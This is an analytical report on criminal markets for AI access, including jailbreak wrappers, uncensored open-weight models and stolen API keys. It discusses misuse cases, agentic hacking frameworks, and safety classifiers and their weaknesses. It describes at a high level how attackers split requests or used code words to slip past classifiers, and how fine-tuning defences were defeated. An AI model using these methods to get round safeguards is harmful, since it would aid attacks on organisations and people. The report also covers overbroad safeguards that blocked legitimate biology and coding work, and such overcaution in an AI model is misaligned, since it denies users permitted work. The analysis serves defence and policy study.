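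Averages can be misleading here because the users of one product differ so much. In a hypothetical group of 95 beginners and five experienced hackers, each person makes ten attempts. The beginners succeed 0.1% of the time and do $1,000 of damage per success, or $950 in all. The experienced hackers succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success, or $250,000 in all. Doubling the number of beginners adds $950 of damage, but raising the experienced hackers' success rate from 5% to 6% adds $50,000. A product that attracts many beginners can therefore add less damage than one that slightly helps a few capable people.

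### What each product changes

A jailbreak wrapper mainly increases *N*, because customers don't need to know how to find a jailbreak or get an account. It can also increase *P* over time. When the AI company releases a better model, the seller can switch to it and every customer gets better answers, as long as the jailbreak still works.

An uncensored model has more effect on *A*, because it is private and permanent, which lets attempts continue for years. It is less capable, so *P* is lower on difficult jobs.

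Resold access without a jailbreak also mainly increases *A*, by making each attempt cheaper.

Fake services waste criminals' money and time, which may reduce harm, but some also supply the rest of the market. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins. The group sold these to other resellers, who could use them to provide real access to Claude.

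### The case for worrying, and the reply

Resale arguably makes the threat worse because one skilled seller can serve hundreds of people who lack that skill. When a jailbreak stops working, the seller can fix it once for all of them, including those who would otherwise have given up. Some sellers also add tools, such as web search in Kriminal.

The argument against resale making the threat worse is that buyers have good alternatives in ordinary chatbots, public jailbreaks and ready-made malware. Even with an unrestricted model, a beginner has to know what to ask for. Someone who gets a working password stealer still has to put it on other people's computers and turn the stolen passwords into money without getting caught.

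A packaged service can help more attacks succeed even if the buyer still lacks this knowledge, which people often call the bottleneck. Suppose a beginner has a 30% chance of getting working malware, a 5% chance of delivering it to a victim and a 20% chance of making money from the result. The chance of doing all three is 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.3%. If the service raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9%. Most attempts still fail, but three times as many succeed. The service makes no difference only if one of the other steps is close to impossible for that person.

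So the disagreement is largely about beginners and whether refusals are what holds them back. A model that also helps with delivery and sorting stolen data would weaken the reply, because it would improve several steps at once.

### How known attackers got their access

AI companies' misuse investigations show what some attackers did with a model and sometimes how they got access to it. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common each means of access is.

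Some attackers had their own accounts. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included two computing undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations and had Claude look for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. The group's work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking, so the group didn't need a chatbot to explain the basics of hacking.

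Others stole their access. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers, entirely on stolen API keys. The activist built a scanner to find keys that companies had accidentally exposed, and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets, and also built a search engine for looking up people linked to the targeted political movement, filling it with tens of millions of records, some from earlier leaks.

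Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took AI keys from the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Another criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

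Anthropic also says that attackers buy stolen keys and logins from brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers too. But in the hacking cases where Anthropic gives enough detail to show how the attacker reached Claude, the attacker either had accounts that Anthropic later banned or stole the keys during the attack. These cases are better evidence that cheap or free access helps attackers than that attackers need a seller.

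Resellers' customers are harder for an AI company to recognize, and people who use uncensored models on private servers don't appear in its records at all. Company reports will therefore tend to overstate the importance of direct use.

### Attacks traced to a packaged service

Neither Anthropic's hacking cases nor the British government's warning about AI-assisted attacks in November links an attack to a branded criminal chatbot such as WormGPT or Kriminal. *Malla*'s limited search of real attacks also found no output from such services.

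Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 is probably the best-documented link between a packaged service and victims. Storm-2139's customers allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The case involves images, not hacking, but the packaging plausibly contributed to the harm because customers were buying both access to the model and a way to bypass its safeguards.

Google's confirmation that Xanthorox used its models is weaker evidence, because it shows what the service ran on but not that any customer used the service to attack someone.

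Few attacks have been traced to packaged services, but this doesn't prove that such attacks are rare. A phishing email carries no record of which model wrote it, and a customer can edit the text before sending it. To connect an attack to a packaged service, an investigator usually needs the attacker's computer, the seller's records or evidence of a payment between them. Fraud victims may never learn that AI was involved. Still, the claim that these services cause a large share of cybercrime needs positive evidence, and subscriber counts and demonstrations of chatbots answering harmful requests don't provide it.

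### Does the attacker's skill still matter?

Anthropic argues that AI has removed the gap in labor and tools that used to separate state-backed groups from individuals. The activist's campaign is good evidence that one person can now do work that used to take several. But Anthropic's account doesn't establish how skilled the activist was beforehand, so the campaign doesn't show that just anyone could do it.

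*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who seemed to be behind it, how much the model contributed and how much harm occurred or could have occurred. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

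Technical skill poorly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The riskiest accounts stood out by the kind of work they gave the model. Most people used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 of the 832 accounts asked for help with malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. In the second half of the year, more people with low or middling skills used the model inside networks they had already entered.

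This counts against the idea that only experts get much out of a model, but less strongly than it may seem. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. A beginner who asked two vague questions and gave up would probably be left out, and omitting such failures makes skill look less important. The score also measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks worked. Its components are added rather than multiplied, so an account can score high without any known victim. Better detection may also explain part of the rise over the year.

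Researchers could answer the question more directly with a controlled experiment. They would randomly assign beginners to use a packaged service, an ordinary chatbot, or only search engines and public tools, then give everyone the same tasks on a practice network. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the packaged service adds to an ordinary chatbot, which is what matters here, while comparing the last two would show how much AI adds. Records of banned accounts can't be used to measure either effect because they have no comparison group.

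The cases show how people use the model when they have direct access. In 80% of them, the user misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands and react to the results. A Telegram bot that only returns text is a poor substitute for this, but an API connection from a reseller is much closer because the buyer can attach an agent to it.

### What agents change

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been warning about such combinations. Its November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model operate hacking tools. Security teams originally used these frameworks to test their own organizations' defenses.

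Faisal (2026) explains in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the model plans a series of steps, runs a tool against the target, reads the result and decides what to try next. It can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, and it tries every password and entry point it comes across. Some of the attacks the NCSC saw took systems offline, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work.

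According to Martin, Artex is the framework attracting the most attention, and it was reportedly used to carry out a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

The NCSC says that the attackers are exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools give them no new abilities. The main change in the formula is therefore to *A*. Suppose that a hacker working by hand can try five targets a week and gets into 4% of them, while an agent tries 200 and gets into 0.5%. The hacker averages 0.2 successes a week and the agent averages one, five times as many, even though each of the agent's attempts is only one-eighth as likely to work.

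Lower costs also make smaller victims worth attacking. An attempt pays when the chance of success, *P*, multiplied by the gain from success is more than the cost. With a 1% chance of success, an attack that takes $100 worth of someone's time pays only if the gain exceeds $10,000. If an agent can do it for $1, the gain only has to exceed $100. The average damage per success may then fall even as total harm rises.

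This depends on cheap access, and the NCSC names both open models and illegal resellers as sources of it. The published accounts of its warning don't give the share of attackers who use each. If most attackers use open models, shutting down resellers would have little effect on the rise.

It is also unclear how much of the rise represents additional attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common partly by replacing manual ones. Incident reports also probably lag behind the attacks.

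Agents weaken one of the main findings from the forums. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners struggled with criminal chatbots because the code often failed unless an expert guided the model. With a chatbot, the user has to run the code, understand the error and know what to ask next, but an agent can do all of that itself. Most of the forum evidence predates the rise the NCSC describes, so it probably understates what a beginner with an agent can do now.

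The finding that few criminals want a branded chatbot holds up better. Anyone can download several of these frameworks for free, and they do more than most of the tools that sellers bundle with their chatbots. Attackers still need a capable model that won't refuse their requests, which makes uncensored models and resold API access more useful to them than a branded chatbot.

Anthropic found that even in highly automated operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Beginners may therefore struggle less with writing code and more with choosing a worthwhile target and making money from it. Agents also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which gives defenders a chance to notice an attacker who doesn't know how to hide.

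### What unrestricted access could be worth

Tests of the newest models with their safeguards turned off suggest what a seller could offer if a jailbreak worked perfectly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the strongest result so far. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in.

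GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

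The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. A real company would also be harder to attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Even so, the cost is low enough to change who can afford such an attack. At $168 per attempt and a 1% chance of success against a real target, an attacker would break even if a success brought in $16,800. A 90% discount on access would cut those figures to $16.80 and $1,680. The attacker would also need much less skill than before, because the model did the technical work by itself in these tests.

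The safeguards are therefore a bigger obstacle than the price. A subscriber to a wrapper can't get GPT-6.2 Astra in the form the institute tested unless the seller has a jailbreak that keeps working for hours without triggering a classifier or an account review. OpenAI's outside testers found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met the company's severity criteria, so a seller who advertises one today is probably lying or selling something weaker.

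If someone found such a jailbreak, resale could do far more damage than it has so far. A skilled attacker who kept it private could attack only as many targets as one person can manage. A seller could give hundreds of customers the same ability within a day, although their combined traffic would also give OpenAI more chances to notice it.

Open-weight models may eventually give criminals the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra without a jailbreak. The best ones have recently trailed closed models by about six to seven months in hacking. If that gap holds, one of them would match Astra around spring 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. Sellers would still have a role at first, because running a model that strong would probably take far more computing power than most criminals own.

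## Which defences work against which kind of service?

An AI company can retrain its model, block a request or close an account, but these measures only affect services that use the company's own systems. They can stop a jailbreak wrapper but not a seller who runs an altered open-weight model, so developers of open-weight models have to take precautions before releasing the weights.

### Screening requests and answers

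Retraining can defeat known jailbreaks, but a seller can look for new ones, so AI companies also rely on safety classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's approach, which starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. The rules for chemistry allow explanations of household chemicals but not instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model with no training to refuse then wrote example requests and answers for each rule. The researchers translated and reworded these, applied known jailbreaks to them, and used the results to train two classifiers. One checks the request, while the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

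Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

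The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further testing exposed. An attacker could scatter a request through a long text so that the first classifier detected only harmless pieces, or have the model answer in code words, which seemed harmless when a classifier checked the answer without the request. Both tricks made the answers worse. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

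The new system reads the answer together with the request. To save computing, it starts with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations the model has already produced. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier that needs more computing. Overall, the system flagged 0.05% of requests and needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous classifiers.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. With only one weakness found in the new system, the difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that it protects better is weaker than the evidence that it costs less.

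### Why hacking is harder to screen than weapons

Both papers tested questions about weapons. Anthropic applied the same two-stage design to hacking for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, according to SC Media. The classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, although the testers did not try to evade them. One outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single messages, The Hacker News (2026) reported, but a competent seller would presumably use less well-known ones.

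The harder problem is deciding what to block. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which offer attackers much more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). Fable 5's classifiers aim to block these for ordinary users because a burglar and a hired tester ask for the same thing.
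- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or taking malware apart to see how it works.

Fraud and scams without malware are outside the scope of these classifiers, though separate ones cover some of the excluded subjects.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate programming work. When Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more routine coding.

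According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch and sent the flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% figure, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. But Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

Anthropic initially went much further in biology and blocked almost every query, as it explained when it later narrowed the restrictions. That frustrated biologists, but most customers could work normally. Blocking almost every programming request would make the product useless to many paying customers.

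### From a flagged request to a banned account

A single flag is poor evidence for banning someone. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence, although a security researcher may also trigger them.

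Resale makes this evidence harder to interpret. A person who sends 50 requests a day, ten of them harmful, stands out because 20% of their requests are harmful. If a reseller puts ten such people in one account with 990 customers who each send 50 harmless requests a day, the harmful share drops to 0.2%. A legitimate app with a few abusive users could look the same. A jailbreak wrapper is easier to recognize than a reseller of plain access because its hidden text recurs in every request.

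Some resellers also spread their traffic over many accounts, as Poison Claude says it does. The steps of one customer's attack can then look like unrelated requests from several people. The AI company has to link the accounts through other evidence, such as payment details or repeated wording.

When a service uses several suppliers, no single supplier can see all of it. If a Kriminal customer orders a file on a target, one supplier might see only a search for a name and another only a request to summarize some text. If one supplier closes the service's account, the accounts with the others still work.

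Companies could share information about jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain them. Resale makes a jailbreak easier to obtain and use in an attack, because a subscriber doesn't have to find or understand it. But xAI couldn't use a shared scale to work out which OpenRouter account belongs to a given seller.

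Identity checks could make banned accounts more expensive to replace, but companies can't always carry them out quickly. In June, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Identity checks also don't stop someone using a stolen key, because the account belongs to a genuine customer.

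### Vetted access for security work

Some companies now block dangerous cyber abilities for most customers and unlock them for people they have checked. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber program, OpenAI loosens its classifiers for work such as analyzing malware and testing patches, but still blocks requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to identify themselves and describe their professional use. OpenAI does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

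Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and writing exploits | Up to 75 |
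| Specialized Access | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Individuals may have to show a government ID and take a live selfie. Organizations seeking Red Team Access need background checks and evidence of their security work. In most cases, Anthropic also keeps records of what members do with the models.

Two other rules directly affect criminal resale. Defense Access currently requires API keys to expire within seven days, and from December 15 it won't allow them at all. The two higher levels already require members to turn off API keys. A thief can use an ordinary stolen key until someone revokes it, which may take much longer than a week.

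The other rule limits approval to a member's own security work. A company needs separate permission to use the models for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, such as wrappers. A criminal would have to lie or get into an account that Anthropic has already approved. ReliaQuest found a trade in such accounts, which suggests that some are trying.

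### Making an open-weight model resist tampering

None of these controls work on a copy of a model that someone else runs. The developer can try to train the model so that its refusals are hard to remove.

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed such a method, called TAR, in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack that fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model would still refuse. In simplified form, training minimizes

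average of *H*(attack(*θ*)) + *λR*(*θ*)

*θ* is the original weights, and *H* measures how strongly the attacked model favors harmful answers over refusals. *R* penalizes damage to ordinary abilities, and *λ* sets how much that damage counts. The method averages over the simulated attacks, so it prepares the model best for attacks that resemble them.

A later method, SEAM, is designed to adjust a model's weights so that training it to give harmful answers also makes its ordinary answers worse. A criminal who fine-tunes the model this way should end up with one that barely works.

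*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Simple, well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. Both defences probably failed because they make harmful knowledge harder to bring out by fine-tuning but leave much of it in the model, where other attacks can reach it.

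In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 scale that gives no credit for empty compliance. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses, one of which was TAR.

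This is a demanding test because it reports the attacker's best result, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers of these defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defense in independent tests lasted several hundred. Current methods may delay a careless attacker, but they would not stop a seller who can download a model that someone else has successfully edited.

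### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, far more than earlier defenses had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool.

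The method suits biology because the most dangerous material is specialized, so a developer can remove it without removing much else. Cybercrime relies far more on ordinary skills. A phishing email is a persuasive business email with a false story, and a password stealer reads files and sends them over a network, as a backup program does. A model trained without any persuasive emails or file-transfer code would write and program poorly.

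A developer could still leave out narrower material, such as collections of working exploits. That might make a model less useful for advanced attacks, but it would also make it less useful to people who fix the same flaws. A packaged service with web search, such as Kriminal, could supply some of the missing information.

### Testing the worst version before release

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could turn them into by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The hacking training used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

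Testing what a model can do before releasing it suits cybercrime better than filtering does, because nobody has to separate harmful knowledge from ordinary knowledge. But the test protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails, and the result can become outdated when someone combines the released model with better hacking tools. Testing does little against fraud, because any model useful enough to release can write a convincing letter.

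### Hosting sites and sales channels

Once a model is released, sites such as Hugging Face can remove altered versions or make them harder to find. They evidently don't remove models just for having weakened refusals, since thousands are openly labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Banning them all would also affect lawful users. A ban might put off a beginner, but a seller needs only one copy, which could come from another site or a private exchange.

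Rules also depend on enforcement, and Poe and FlowGPT left up most of the malicious chatbots that the *Malla* researchers reported.

Both kinds of packaged service need customers and payments, so defenders can also target the seller, as Microsoft did when it sued Storm-2139. This can work whatever the backend model is, but the many later products called WormGPT suggest that shutting down one seller doesn't end demand.

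### Do blocked buyers give up or move?

If a commercial model becomes hard to jailbreak, a seller will probably try another commercial model first. FAR.AI's tests found that the cost of a jailbreak varies widely between companies, so one company's improvement may mainly send criminals to a competitor.

If every leading model became hard to jailbreak, the effect would depend on how many people switched to open-weight models and how much harm they could do with them. Let *m* be the fraction who switch and *r* the harm each then does, relative to what they did before. The share of the original harm that remains is

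*m* × *r*

If 70% of criminals switch and each does 80% as much harm as before, 56% of the harm remains. Criminals who write scam letters probably do about as much harm after switching, so restrictions help only if some of them give up. Those trying to break into a well-defended network might do almost no harm after switching until open-weight models catch up. Restrictions on the strongest models can therefore give defenders several extra months, even if every criminal eventually switches.

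Nobody has measured *m* by following the same criminals before and after a restriction. The closest evidence is the Cambridge study, in which some forum users turned to local models when jailbreaks kept failing. Packaged services probably make switching easier, because a seller can change the backend without asking customers to install anything.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders, because attackers are unlikely to rely on models that companies monitor when open-weight ones are only a few months behind. Saxe wants defenders to have the best tools because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it.

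Anthropic's account of the Amazon case offers some support for this. According to that account, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. Blocking the researchers' technique therefore did little to hinder attackers and inconvenienced some programmers.

Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker can also use a new exploit immediately, while a defender has to test and install the fix on every affected machine.

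The burden on legitimate researchers is easier to see. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so an independent tester who needs to write exploits may have no way to get access. A small firm without standard accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing longer waits.

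Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Restrictions can therefore push defenders who are refused access, as well as criminals, towards uncensored models. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced wider vetted access and $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

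How much displacement matters also depends on what criminals do with the open-weight models they already have. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April and withheld from general release. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. One reason is that an exploit is only part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

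By the end of October, after a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still mostly held this view but was nervous about it. A month or two is too short to settle the question, especially since victims may discover and report attacks much later.

Moving criminals to open-weight models also makes their attacks harder to investigate. Anthropic's investigators could reconstruct attacks because the requests had passed through the company's systems, but they would have no record of requests sent to a model on a private server. This is a reason not to block low-risk requests too aggressively.

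The case for restrictions is strongest for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Anthropic partly follows this principle by trying to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing many searches those models can already do. Developers have to update such restrictions as open-weight models improve.

### What potential victims can do

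A victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used, and most protective measures don't depend on the model. The NCSC says established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. It warns that an automated tool can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

On December 1, after GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, the agency told organizations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Installing fixes quickly matters more now that a model can turn a published fix into an exploit before users have installed it.

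Teaching employees to look for spelling mistakes is less useful when phishing emails are better written. Phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys, are a better defence because they work only on the genuine website. Even an employee who believes the email may be unable to give the attacker a usable password. For payment fraud, a company can require staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number they already have.

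Companies that use AI models can reduce the damage from LLMjacking with short-lived credentials, spending limits and alerts for unusual use. They should also watch AI services they have never turned on, since a thief may activate them.

Monitoring can catch today's noisy hacking agents, but the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier, so monitoring can't replace fixing the weaknesses that let attackers in.
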